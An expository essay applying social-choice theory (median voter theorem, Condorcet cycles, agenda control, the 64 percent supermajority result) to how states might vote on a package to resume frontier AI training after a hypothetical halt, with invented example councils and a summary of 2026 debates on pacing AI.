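# Who sets the agenda when states vote on a package to resume frontier AI training

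## Why ending an AI halt is not a yes-or-no vote

A halt on frontier AI training would be an international ban on using more than a set amount of computation to train an AI system. Frontier systems are the most capable of their day, and they usually take the most computation to train. No such halt is in force. If states agreed to one, they would need a way to end it. If they chose to do that by vote, the result would depend heavily on who may write the proposal, who may change it and how many states have to support it.

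Training compute is the total amount of computation used to train a model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is a different unit that measures speed in operations per second. A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of tokens (word fragments in the training text). A model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion tokens of training text therefore takes about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand chips that each sustain 10¹⁵ operations per second would need about ten weeks to train it.

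Compute appeals to regulators because an inspector can estimate it before a training run starts, from the number of chips and how long they will run, whereas nobody can test a model before it exists. The European Union's AI Act already sets a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, above which it presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk and imposes extra duties. A halt would forbid training runs above the threshold but allow smaller runs and the continued use of existing models.

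### Calls to slow down, July to December 2026

In July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that lists 1,386 signatories, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They wrote that the world has no such tools today, and they did not ask for a halt.

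In September, Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) proposed three steps: outside evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common limits among companies in democratic countries, and then coordination with authoritarian governments as far as possible. On Saturday 12 September, the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, Berkowitz (2026) recounted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all backed Amodei's call, White reported in *AI leaders support call to slow pace of frontier development*. The call was well short of a halt, since Amodei had written that pacing "does not mean halting model training".

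Governments were less enthusiastic. A spokesperson for China's foreign ministry accused American organisations of fearmongering and, by White's account, said China had no plans to slow down. At the start of September, a White House official had said Washington would press G20 members not to create new AI oversight bodies, according to Stan (2026) in *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything*. At the end of the month, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino (2026) described as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Britain wants to go further, and Prime Minister Andy Burnham hopes to secure a G20 compact on AI when Britain leads the group in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

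The argument turned to a pause around 30 November, when Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, disagreed the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He argued for pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then negotiating an international slowdown. If the talks failed, he wanted development to resume as slowly as it could without losing to China. On 6 December Amodei wrote that the US industry should join "a truly global, verifiable pause that included China", in a post quoted at length in International Business Times' *Top AI Companies Keep Urging Caution With Its Development* (2026). He put the chances of such a pause at "very low" and thought it especially unlikely to last.

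That is a fair summary of the prospects as of 7 December. But the exit rules would still matter early on, because states would have to write them before anyone signed. A government has reason to stay out of a halt if it doubts it could ever get out, and reason to demand rules that make the halt difficult to end if it fears a hasty restart. Researchers have already published draft halt agreements that include decision rules.

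### Three things to settle at once

Anthropic has already faced a small version of this problem. It delayed the pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the quality of its alignment, according to a passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The decision combined what to pause, what standard to reach and a rough date for starting again. Altman and his OpenAI colleague Greg Brockman have proposed something similar for the whole industry, with labs agreeing on limits to how capable AI may become and safeguards required before each step up, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026).

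A company can settle the terms for resuming training in one meeting, but states would have to vote on a *resumption package*, a single proposal that fixes a compute limit, safety conditions and a timetable for easing the halt. Each part of a package that can be adjusted separately is a *dimension*. It makes sense to count at least three dimensions, since "safety conditions" could easily be split into inspections, security standards and tests of finished models.

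The parts of a package are hard to vote on one at a time because the right answer on one part depends on the others. For example, a state might accept a hundredfold rise in the compute limit if inspectors sat in every large data centre, but only a twofold rise if they did not. It cannot say which limit it prefers until it knows whether there will be inspectors. If states vote on the limit first, this state may support the hundredfold rise because it expects inspections, and the other states may then reject the inspections.

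A state's preferred date for resuming training can depend on the compute limit. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability out of the same amount of compute, so a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP would permit stronger models in 2032 than in 2028. But waiting gives inspectors time to learn the job. A cautious state could reasonably want either a later date with a higher limit or an earlier date with a lower one, and it could not express that on a ballot that treats the date and the limit separately.

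Even a bare question such as "Shall the halt end?" is a package, with no compute limit, no conditions and an immediate start. Somebody still chose to put that package on the ballot and leave the others off.

### A council votes on a restart

Suppose a halt bans training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, and a council of five invented states, Ardan, Belmora, Corvia, Dunmar and Elstria, can ease it. Each state has an *ideal point*, the package it likes best. Ardan's is a limit of 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP, with resident inspectors and outside tests of every new model, starting in five years. Elstria's is a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, with companies reporting on themselves, starting now. The other three fall in between, but their order may differ across dimensions. Belmora, for example, might want a low compute limit but an early start.

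The council's secretariat is the *agenda setter*, meaning that it drafts the proposals and decides which ones come to a vote and in what order. In another council, the agenda setter might be a rotating chair, a scientific panel or any member that chooses to speak first. If the secretariat proposes a limit of 10²⁵ FLOP, resident inspectors and a start in eighteen months, the five states may only accept or reject this under a *closed rule*. Under an *open rule* they may also amend it, so Dunmar could move to replace eighteen months with six.

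The *threshold* is the share of votes that a proposal needs to pass. With a threshold of three-fifths, three of the five states can pass the package. If all five must agree, each state has a *veto*, the power to block a proposal alone. A treaty could also give a veto to one named state, such as the one with the most data centres, and otherwise decide by majority vote.

If the proposal fails, the *default* applies. Here the default is that the halt stays as it is, so the states that want a restart have to find the votes. If the treaty had instead given the halt an expiry date, the default would be unrestricted training, and the states that want to keep some limit would have to find the votes. The same five states, with the same preferences, could therefore reach very different outcomes depending on the default.

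A package is *unbeaten* if no other package can win the required votes against it, and the *core* is the set of all unbeaten packages. The core is sometimes empty because of a *cycle*, in which package A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A under the same voting rule. The next section gives an example of a cycle in a restart vote.

### If only the compute limit were at stake

Cycles need not arise when there is only one dimension. The Scottish economist Duncan Black showed why in a 1948 article, *On the Rationale of Group Decision-making*. Suppose the council has already agreed on conditions and timing, and only the compute limit is open. The states' favourite limits, as multiples of the existing 10²⁴ FLOP, are 2 for Ardan, 5 for Belmora, 10 for Corvia, 40 for Dunmar and 100 for Elstria. Suppose also that each state likes a limit less the further it is from its favourite, measured by how many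 times too high or too low it is. Belmora, for example, finds 1 (five times too low) worse than 10 (twice too high).

Corvia is the median voter: two states want less than Corvia does and two want more. These are the results when Corvia's favourite, 10, meets various rivals under simple majority rule:

| Rival limit | Votes for 10 | Votes for the rival |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the halt stays as it is) | Belmora, Corvia, Dunmar, Elstria | Ardan |
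| 2 | Belmora, Corvia, Dunmar, Elstria | Ardan |
| 5 | Corvia, Dunmar, Elstria | Ardan, Belmora |
| 40 | Ardan, Belmora, Corvia | Dunmar, Elstria |
| 100 | Ardan, Belmora, Corvia | Dunmar, Elstria |

The limit of 10 wins every time, and it would beat any other number. Corvia, Dunmar and Elstria prefer 10 to any lower limit, because the lower limit is further from what each of them wants. Ardan, Belmora and Corvia prefer 10 to any higher limit for the same reason. Either way, 10 gets three of the five votes. This is Black's median voter theorem, and the same argument proves it for any odd number of voters. With an even number there can be two middle voters and some ties, but the idea still holds.

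The median is also hard to shift with an extreme demand. If Elstria raised its demand from 100 to 10,000, the average of the five favourites would rise sharply, but the median would stay at 10.

Black's condition is that preferences are single-peaked, meaning each voter has one favourite level and likes the alternatives less the further they are from it on either side. This is plausible for a compute limit, but not certain. Dunmar, for example, might have huge data centres but mediocre researchers. Its first choice could be a high limit, which lets it use the data centres, and its second no rise at all, which holds everyone back equally. It would like a middling limit least, because that favours rivals with better algorithms. With enough voters like Dunmar, Black's guarantee no longer holds, even in one dimension.

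The second gap concerns power more than preferences. The theorem shows that 10 would win any vote it was in, but not that 10 will ever reach the ballot. If any state may propose and voting continues, some state will eventually propose 10, and no other proposal can then defeat it. But an agenda setter who controls the ballot and prefers another number has no reason to propose 10.

If the threshold rises from three votes to four, the halt's existing limit of 1 can still be beaten, but 10 is no longer the only limit that can't be. Every limit from 5 to 40 is now unbeatable, because at most three states would support any move up or down from it. If Belmora proposes first and asks for 5, everyone except Ardan prefers 5 to the existing limit, so it passes, and no later proposal can get four votes against it. If Elstria goes first instead and asks for 20, Belmora finds 20 too high by a factor of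 four but the existing limit too low by a factor of five, so it votes yes along with Corvia, Dunmar and Elstria, and no later proposal can beat 20 either.

The five states want exactly the same things in both versions, yet the permitted compute differs fourfold. The higher threshold protected whatever passed first, which made the first proposal more valuable. A government negotiating a halt might well focus on getting a high threshold, assuming it would prevent a bad restart. In this example, that would have been a poor substitute for the right to propose. But the example has only five voters and one dimension, and real packages would have at least three dimensions, so it doesn't settle whether who proposes matters more than how many votes a proposal needs.

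## Three blocs and one package: how majority voting goes in circles

The median voter theorem needs a single dimension. With several dimensions, every package may lose a majority vote to some other package. In an invented example, a council of states can ease a halt by simple majority, and the states have formed three equal blocs, each of which votes as one. Every resumption package gets three scores from 0 to 1, for how much compute it allows, how strict its safety conditions are and how early training restarts. A zero means a token rise in the compute limit, no new conditions, or the latest starting date that any state has suggested. A package that scores (0, 0, 0) would change so little that it counts here as the halt itself.

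The Compute bloc is building large data centres that will take years to finish. It wants a high compute limit, no new conditions, and no restart before it is ready, so its ideal point is (1, 0, 0). The Safety bloc wants the strictest conditions and only a small, late rise in compute, so its ideal point is (0, 1, 0). The Early bloc, whose companies are good at getting results from few chips, wants to start at once, without inspectors, and under a low limit that keeps better-equipped rivals from pulling ahead. Its ideal point is (0, 0, 1).

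Each bloc prefers whichever package is nearer its ideal point. To find the distance, take the difference on each dimension, square it, add the three squares and take the square root. Package P, at (0.6, 0.4, 0), differs from the Compute bloc's ideal point by 0.4 on compute, by 0.4 on conditions and by nothing on the date, so the distance is √(0.16 + 0.16), or 0.57. These are the distances for the halt and three packages:

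| Package | From the Compute bloc | From the Safety bloc | From the Early bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt (0, 0, 0) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| P (0.6, 0.4, 0) | 0.57 | 0.85 | 1.23 |
| Q (0, 0.6, 0.4) | 1.23 | 0.57 | 0.85 |
| R (0.4, 0, 0.6) | 0.85 | 1.23 | 0.57 |

A smaller number is better for the bloc in question, so the votes follow directly:

| Vote | For the first | For the second | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
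| P against the halt | Compute, Safety | Early | P |
| Q against the halt | Safety, Early | Compute | Q |
| R against the halt | Compute, Early | Safety | R |
| Q against P | Safety, Early | Compute | Q |
| R against Q | Compute, Early | Safety | R |
| P against R | Compute, Safety | Early | P |

All three packages beat the halt two to one, so a majority exists for a restart. But Q beats P, R beats Q and P beats R. This is called a Condorcet cycle, after the Marquis de Condorcet, the French mathematician who described the pattern in the 1780s. Each bloc's ranking is consistent. The Compute bloc ranks P above R above Q, the Safety bloc ranks Q above P above R, and the Early bloc ranks R above Q above P. The cycle arises because a different pair of blocs forms the majority in each of these three votes.

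### The package that comes last wins

Suppose the council's chair puts two packages to a vote and then puts the winner against the third, as English-speaking legislatures commonly do with amendments. Suppose also that voting is sincere, meaning that each bloc votes for whichever of the two packages it prefers. If the first vote is between P and Q, Q wins and then loses to R. If it is between Q and R, R wins and then loses to P. If it is between R and P, P wins and then loses to Q.

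The package that the chair holds back until the end always wins, because the only package that could beat it has already lost. Adding the halt to the ballot makes no difference, since it loses to every package. A chair who favours the Early bloc would therefore hold back R, and one who favours the Compute bloc would hold back P. The chair can do this without having a vote, and each decision has the support of two of the three blocs. Blocs that looked ahead could spoil the plan by voting against their immediate preference.

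### When an unbeaten package exists

Every possible package in this example loses to some other package, not just P, Q and R. Each pair of blocs has a straight line through its two ideal points, and no package lies on all three lines. So for any package, there is at least one line that it is not on. The point on that line nearest to the package is closer to both blocs' ideal points than the package is, so those two blocs prefer it and can agree on it.

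Even an equal compromise of (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) loses to another package. It is 0.82 from every ideal point, so all three blocs prefer it to the halt, and it also beats P, Q and R. But (0.5, 0.5, 0) is only 0.71 from the Compute and Safety blocs' ideal points, so those two blocs would outvote the Early bloc to adopt it.

In 1967 the American economist Charles Plott worked out when an unbeaten package, one that no simple majority can improve on, can exist in more than one dimension. If the number of voters is odd and no two share an ideal point, a package that is not at the edge of what is possible is unbeaten only if it is one voter's ideal point and the other voters form pairs that want to move away from it in exactly opposite directions. Bhattacharya and Ciardiello (2022) point out in *On spatial majority voting with an even (vis-a-vis odd) number of voters* that an unbeaten package defeats every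 rival when the number of voters is odd, but that a lone unbeaten package generally fails to defeat at least one rival when the number is even.

Five states that disagree only about compute and the date could meet Plott's condition. One state is in the middle, at (0.5, 0.5). Two differ from it only over compute, at (0.2, 0.5) and (0.9, 0.5), and two differ only over the date, at (0.5, 0.1) and (0.5, 0.8). No package beats the middle state's, because any change that pleases one state in a pair displeases the other. The two states in each pair must lie in opposite directions from the middle, but they need not be equally far from it. If the last state wants slightly more compute, so that its ideal point moves from (0.5, 0.8) to (0.55, 0.8), the middle package loses to (0.51, 0.499) by three votes to two.

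The condition is therefore very fragile, and real governments' preferences would almost never satisfy it. McKelvey, Ordeshook and Ungar (1980), in *Conditions for Voting Equilibria in Continuous Voter Distributions*, showed that the same requirement applies in a slightly different form to a very large electorate. For any cone of directions leading away from the package, as many voters must want to move into the cone as into its mirror image.

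### A chain of votes to almost anywhere

The cycles can extend far beyond a few sensible packages near the middle. The political scientist Richard McKelvey (1976), in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control*, proved this for voters who judge packages by straight-line distance. If no package is unbeaten in a space of two or more dimensions, a chain of majority votes can lead from any package to any other.

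McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, extended the result to nearly all pairs of packages under much weaker assumptions. Voters' preferences have to change without sudden jumps, and no two voters may have preferences that coincide in any neighbourhood of the space. The chain can even end at a package that every voter likes less than another one available, as McKelvey noted. Three votes are enough to do that to the invented council, starting from the equal compromise:

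| Current package | Proposal | Blocs that vote for the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) | Compute, Safety |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.8, 0, 0.2) | Compute, Early |
| (0.8, 0, 0.2) | Halt (0, 0, 0) | Safety, Early |

The council ends up with the halt, which all three blocs like less than the compromise they began with, even though at each vote a majority got something it preferred to the package in force.

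*Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) gives the proof in two dimensions with straight-line distance, where it is easiest to follow. A median line has no more than half of the ideal points on either side, so with an odd number of voters a majority is always on the line or beyond it. Every package on the straight path between an original package and its mirror image across a median line beats the original, because it is closer to the ideal points of all voters on the median line or on the far side.

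An unbeaten package exists only if all the median lines cross at one point. The smallest circle that touches or crosses every median line is called the yolk. When the lines do not all cross at one point, the current package and the yolk's centre lie on the same side of at least one median line that just touches the yolk, wherever the package is. Reflecting the package in that line moves it farther from the centre, and a proposal placed just short of the reflection wins a majority. The setter can repeat this step to move the outcome outward as far as necessary.

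A package always beats another that is more than one diameter of the circle farther from the centre. Once the chain has gone far enough out, it can therefore return to any chosen target in a single vote.

### How much power this gives the agenda setter

If the Compute bloc holds the chair and voting starts from the halt, the bloc can reach its ideal point in two votes. The chair first proposes (0.8, 0.7, 0), a high limit with strict conditions, which passes because the Compute and Safety blocs both prefer it to the halt. The chair then proposes (1, 0, 0), which raises the limit further and drops the conditions. The Safety bloc votes no. The Early bloc dislikes both packages but votes yes, because the second is 1.41 from its ideal point and the first is 1.46. If the chair can then close the session, the second package stands, although the Safety and Early blocs would both prefer the halt.

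This depends on conditions that a real chair may not have. Feld and colleagues list several, most of which McKelvey had already recognised. The setter has to know every voter's preferences. Voters have to act on differences as small as that between 1.46 and 1.41, and if the Early bloc abstained, the second proposal would fail. The setter also has to be free to hold as many votes as needed, in any order. If the rules required a final vote against the halt, (1, 0, 0) would lose. The Compute bloc would then have to settle for something like (0.7, 0.3, 0), which the Safety bloc barely prefers to the halt.

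The size of the yolk also matters because, according to Feld and colleagues' calculation, each vote can move the outcome outward by at most the yolk's diameter. Moves towards the centre are always easy. In the example with five states, after the small shift that unseated the middle package, the yolk's radius is less than 0.02 on the same scale, so a setter would need at least ten successive votes to get from the middle package to the ideal point at (0.9, 0.5). McKelvey's theorem still applies in full, but few councils would hold that many votes.

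With the three blocs, the circle's radius is 0.41, half the distance from the centre to any ideal point, and two votes were enough. Feld and colleagues expect the circle to be small relative to the spread of ideal points when there are many voters. But a council of a hundred states behaves as though it had three voters if the states vote in three disciplined blocs.

A rule against large changes also helps. Feld and colleagues worked out a case where the circle has a radius of 1 and no proposal may be more than 6 away from the current package. When the current package is 2 from the centre, the rule makes no difference, and a single vote can move the outcome outward by up to 2. At a distance of 10, a single vote can move it outward by at most about 0.6, and at 30 by only 0.2. A resumption treaty could similarly let each package change the compute limit or the timetable only slightly. That would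 slow down an agenda setter who wanted an extreme package, but it would also slow down a council that had agreed on a large step.

### Voting on one dimension at a time

A simpler remedy is to forbid packages. Kenneth Shepsle (1979), in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, argued that legislatures avoid endless cycling largely because they assign different subjects to different committees and restrict what members may amend. Together with the members' preferences, such rules can produce what Shepsle called a structure-induced equilibrium, a result that holds because the rules keep out the proposals that would defeat it.

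The council could set up separate committees for the compute limit, safety conditions and the timetable, with a rule that no proposal may change more than one of these dimensions. Cycles then disappear, because each dimension has a median voter. The blocs want scores of 1, 0 and 0 on compute, so the median is 0. The medians for safety conditions and the timetable are also 0. The result is (0, 0, 0), the halt, wherever the council starts and whichever dimension it takes first.

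Yet all three blocs prefer (⅓, ⅓, ⅓) to the halt, because it is 0.82 from each bloc's ideal package and the halt is 1 away. The council cannot reach it by voting on one score at a time, because all three scores would have to rise together. Only the Compute bloc favors raising the compute limit alone, so that proposal fails, and the other two increases fail for the same reason. The halt is therefore stable under this procedure.

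*Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller 2015) describes related paradoxes with yes-or-no issues, including one in which five voters decide three issues by majority and three of the five lose on two of them. In the council, by contrast, each bloc wins two of the three votes, yet all three are unhappy with the combined result.

The Compute bloc wants the highest limit whatever the conditions, so this failure does not arise because a state cannot choose a limit until it knows whether there will be inspectors. *Majority Voting in Multidimensional Policy Spaces* (De Donder, Le Breton and Peluso, 2010) distinguishes separate votes taken in a fixed sequence from separate votes that have no order. The two methods can give different results when preferences on one dimension depend on another.

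Somebody also has to decide which questions to vote on separately. Feld and Grofman (1988), in *Majority rule outcomes and the structure of debate …*, illustrate this with a university department hiring a new member. It could vote first on seniority and then on whether it wants a theorist or an empirical researcher, or it could vote first on the candidate's ideology and then on the breadth of their research. Both pairs of questions might describe the candidates equally well, but the choice of pair could change who is hired.

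The three blocs could also vote on different questions. The first is what the three scores should add up to, which is a rough measure of how much the package changes. Every bloc's ideal point adds up to 1, so they agree on 1. The second is how far the compute score should exceed the conditions score. The Compute, Safety and Early blocs want 1, −1 and 0, so the median is 0. The third is how far the average of those two scores should exceed the earliness score. The Compute and Safety blocs both want 0.5 and the Early bloc wants −1, so the median is 0.5. The only package that fits all three answers is (0.5, 0.5, 0).

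The Early bloc would much rather have kept the original questions, because this package is farther from its ideal point (1.22) than the halt is (1). Whoever writes the committees' terms of reference therefore has a good deal of influence over the restart, even if each committee follows its own median voter. Letting the council vote on the terms of reference may not help. Feld and Grofman note that with three voters and two dimensions, the possible results of different sets of questions also form a cycle.

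Feld and Grofman nonetheless think well of the method. It finds the unbeaten package whenever there is one, and in three dimensions its results stay within about 1.7 times the yolk's radius from the centre, or 0.71 for the council. This limit is loose here, since the halt is only 0.58 from the centre. With many voters the range would usually be much narrower, and they suggest that participants might do better to tolerate the effects than to fight over them.

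### Are cycles common in practice?

Legislatures don't constantly reverse themselves, as we would expect them to if majorities could easily undo one another's decisions. The American economist Gordon Tullock raised this objection in a well-known essay. As quoted in LegBranch's *Things Institutionalists Know that You Should*, he observed that there is no endless cycling in the real world, and that legislatures pass acts promptly and then leave them alone for long periods.

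Mackie (2003), in *Democracy Defended*, took the objection much further. The main target was William Riker, the American political scientist who did most to popularise the idea that majority decisions are arbitrary. Riker first held that cycles are common but hard to detect. Later, by Mackie's account, Riker conceded that cycles rarely arise by themselves but argued that politicians create them on major issues by introducing new alternatives and new dimensions. Mackie went through the published examples one by one and concluded that almost all of them were mistaken. The examples included Riker's claim that a contrived cycle led to the American Civil War, and an alleged cycle among a sales tax, an income tax and an excise tax in the House of Representatives in 1932.

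Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, praised Mackie's historical case studies as the finest part of his book, but found him less convincing on why Riker might be wrong in theory. Dowding reports that critics of Riker's school say it has found only a dozen or so examples of agenda manipulation in nearly 3,000 years of politics.

The most important reply is that preferences can cycle without votes cycling. In *Why so much stability?*, Shepsle and Weingast (2012) put this distinction at the centre of their answer to Tullock. In the council, a chair might propose P, see it beat the halt and close the session. The minutes would record one proposal and one clear majority, but not that Q would have beaten P, because Q never came to a vote. Voting on one dimension at a time also hides cycles, because it keeps any package that changes several things at once off the ballot. On this view,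 the stability that Tullock observed may come from procedure, which gives real power to whoever controls it.

Ranked ballots help with this difficulty because they record preferences that an ordinary vote does not reveal. Grofman (1993), in *Public Choice, Civic Republicanism, and American Politics*, reports a study he did with Scott Feld of elections in which voters ranked the candidates. Every election had a candidate who would have beaten each of the others head to head. In two-thirds of the elections the majority's ranking was consistent from top to bottom, and in the rest the only cycles were a few places down the list.

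That evidence is strong for elections but applies only partly to resumption packages. Grofman attributes the lack of cycles partly to shared values and to the habit of placing candidates on a left-right scale, which can come from the news media or from a minority of voters with clear ideologies. Voters may also distinguish only the few candidates they know and lump the rest together. Governments negotiating a restart would study every clause and could write new packages during the talks, whereas voters must choose from the candidates on the ballot. This makes Riker's later argument more plausible for treaty talks than it was for the historical cases, although Mackie's demand for proof that such manipulation is frequent and harmful would still apply.

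States, too, could line up on something like a left-to-right scale. Suppose one bloc wants plenty of compute, few conditions and an early start, at (1, 0, 1), a second wants the reverse, at (0, 1, 0), and a third is halfway between them, at (0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The ideal points now lie on a straight line, no other package beats the middle bloc's, and the order of voting no longer decides the outcome as long as that package reaches the ballot. A council would be in this position if its members differed mainly in how cautious they were. It would be closer to the first example if states with data centres, states that wanted inspections and states in a hurry were three separate groups.

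## The 64 percent result and what it requires

If simple majorities can keep replacing one another's packages, a council can make each package harder to replace by raising the voting threshold. When every state must agree, nothing can replace a package that is some state's ideal point, because that state would vote against the change. A threshold between a bare majority and unanimity can also be high enough for an unbeaten package to exist. In *On 64%-Majority Rule* (Econometrica, 1988), the economists Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff found that 64 percent is enough, however many dimensions a package has, as long as voters' ideal points are spread out in a suitable way. Their 1991 paper, *Aggregation and Social Choice*, extended this result to many more distributions of voters.

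They presented the result as a counterpart to Black's median voter theorem. With several dimensions there is usually no median voter, so they used the mean voter, an imaginary voter whose ideal point is the average of all voters' ideal points. In the example with three blocs, the mean voter's ideal point is the equal compromise, (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which no bloc ranks first.

### Why the mean voter is hard to outvote

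If each voter prefers the nearer of two packages, A and B, then every voter prefers the package on their own side of the plane that cuts the line from A to B halfway, at right angles. Mathematicians call everything on one side of a plane a half-space.

Now let A be the mean voter's ideal point. The plane lies between A and B, so sliding it back until it passes through A can only add voters to B's side. B's support therefore can't exceed the largest share of voters on one side of any plane through A. If that share is 58 percent, no package can win 60 percent of the votes against A.

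The mathematician Branko Grünbaum found the limit in 1960 for convex bodies, which are solids without dents or holes. As *Grünbaum's inequality for sections* (2017) explains, the inequality gives the smallest part of a convex body that a flat cut through its centroid, or average point, can leave on one side. With n dimensions, that part is (n/(n+1))ⁿ of the volume. If voters evenly fill the body, the other side therefore holds at most this share of them:

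1 − (n/(n+1))ⁿ

The worst shapes are cones, such as triangles and pyramids. A triangle's centroid is two-thirds of the way from any corner to the opposite side. A cut through it parallel to that side leaves a smaller triangle with sides two-thirds as long and 4/9 of the area, so the other piece has 5/9, or 55.6 percent. A pyramid's centroid is three-quarters of the way from the tip to the base, so a cut through it parallel to the base leaves a smaller pyramid with 27/64 of the volume, and the other piece has 37/64, or 57.8 percent.

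Suppose a very large council votes on packages scored for compute, conditions and earliness, and its members' ideal points are spread evenly over the packages whose scores add up to at most 1. These packages form a pyramid with a triangular base, and the mean voter's ideal point is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25). A proposal to restart slightly later, at (0.25, 0.25, 0.23), wins the votes of everyone whose ideal earliness score is below 0.24. They make up 56.1 percent of the council, so the proposal would pass by simple majority but fail at 60 percent. A smaller delay would win slightly more support, but no change to the mean package would win more than 57.8 percent.

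### How evenly the voters must be spread

Real ideal points would be spread unevenly, with voters packed more thickly around some packages than others. Caplin and Nalebuff's conditions let this density vary but rule out deep gaps. A density is concave if, halfway between any two packages, it is at least the average of the densities at the two ends. It is log-concave if its logarithm has that property, which is easier to satisfy. If the densities at the two ends are 1 and 9, a concave density must be at least 5 in the middle, and a log-concave one at least 3. The bell curve is log-concave but not concave.

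The limit for concave densities follows from applying Grünbaum's inequality in one more dimension. The voters are like sand heaped on a map of the packages, with more sand where there are more voters. If the density is concave, the heap is a convex body evenly filled with sand. The heap has n + 1 dimensions, so the formula becomes 1 − ((n+1)/(n+2))ⁿ⁺¹. For log-concave densities the limit is 1 − 1/e, or about 63.2 percent, in any number of dimensions. Rounding that up gives the 64 percent in Caplin and Nalebuff's title.

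| Dimensions | Most votes against the mean package, evenly spread voters | The same, concave density | The same, log-concave density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0% | 55.6% | 63.2% |
| 2 | 55.6% | 57.8% | 63.2% |
| 3 | 57.8% | 59.0% | 63.2% |
| 10 | 61.4% | 61.6% | 63.2% |
| No limit | 63.2% | 63.2% | 63.2% |

The first row also shows that the median can be a better package to defend than the mean. With one dimension and a lopsided density, up to 63.2 percent of voters can be on one side of the mean, but no more than half can be on either side of the median.

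The 1991 proof relies on a theorem by András Prékopa and Christer Borell. The theorem shows, roughly, that if a density of voters in several dimensions has no deep gaps, then the totals from adding up the voters slice by slice have none either. This reduces the problem to one dimension, because only the number of voters in the slices on each side of the cut matters.

*A generalization of Grünbaum's inequality* (2024) covers cuts that miss the centroid. This is useful because a negotiated package is unlikely to land exactly on the mean, and even a small miss can matter. In the large council, a slightly later restart would beat a package at (0.25, 0.25, 0.30) with nearly 65.7 percent of the votes, enough to pass under a 64 percent rule.

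In one dimension, *Grünbaum's inequality for Gaussian and convex probability measures* (2025) extends the inequality to a much wider class of distributions, including some in which a few voters are very far from the rest. Caplin and Nalebuff's 64 percent figure does not hold for all of them. If every state wants a compute limit of at least 1, and the share that wants more than x is 1/x², the mean is 2 and 75 percent of the states want less than that. A few governments with very large demands could raise the mean so far that a 64 percent rule no longer stops the other states from voting it down.

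The average also depends on the scale. The five invented states favoured limits of 2, 5, 10, 40 and 100 times the existing one. The ordinary average of these is 31.4, but if the council measures limits by how many times too high or too low they are, as those states do, the average is 13.2. The median is 10 on either scale.

The result also requires that, for any two packages, a flat plane separate the voters who prefer one from those who prefer the other. According to *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences* (Crès and Tvede, 2025), Caplin and Nalebuff took this approach to preferences from the French economist Jean-Michel Grandmont and combined it with earlier work on supermajorities. Preferences based on straight-line distance satisfy the condition, but if one state cares mostly about inspections and another mostly about the date, the boundary need not be flat.

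A mathematical fix is to treat the weight each state puts on each dimension as another characteristic of that state. A package with three dimensions then requires six numbers per state, three positions and three weights. The limit of 63.2 percent still applies, since it doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, but the states must now be spread without deep gaps across all six numbers together.

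### An unbeaten package is one thing, no cycles another

A council can have an unbeaten package and still have a cycle. Suppose the three blocs found a package S, perhaps one with a shared fund for inspections, that all of them preferred to P, Q and R. S would beat all three, and possibly no other package would beat it. But P, Q and R would still form a cycle, and a council that never considered S could keep replacing one with another indefinitely.

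Under Caplin and Nalebuff's conditions, a 64 percent rule also rules out cycles. The supporters of any successful proposal occupy a half-space containing at least 64 percent of the voters, and every such half-space contains the mean voter. The mean voter therefore prefers each new package to the one it replaces. In a cycle, the mean voter would have to prefer A to C, C to B and B to A, which is impossible for anyone with a consistent ranking.

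Under a 64 percent rule, with a suitable spread of voters and straight-line distances, every successful proposal is closer to the mean voter's ideal point than the package before it. This greatly reduces the power that McKelvey's chains of votes give an agenda setter. The setter can still decide which of the closer packages to propose and when to stop, but cannot move the council farther from the mean voter's ideal point.

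*Sixty-Four Percent Majority Rule in Ducal Venice* (Coggins and Perali, 1998) describes an early rule that matches the formula. From 1268 the Venetians chose their head of state, the doge, by a procedure that ended with 41 electors, of whom 25 had to agree. That is 61 percent, roughly the limit for voters spread evenly over eight dimensions. Coggins and Perali say the 1988 result gives a single winner as well as no cycles, if the threshold is chosen suitably. But there is a single winner only at the lowest threshold that leaves any package unbeaten. At a fixed 64 percent, many packages may be unbeaten.

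### Three blocs can defeat a 64 percent rule

The three equal blocs from the earlier example break the condition on spread as badly as possible, because all the voters are at three points with nobody in between. Each of P, Q and R beats another with the votes of two of the three blocs, or 66.7 percent, so a 64 percent rule does not stop the cycle. The mean voter's package loses to (0.5, 0.5, 0) by the same margin. A two-thirds rule also fails if exactly two-thirds is enough to pass a package, as it usually is. If the rule requires more than two-thirds, each bloc has a veto.

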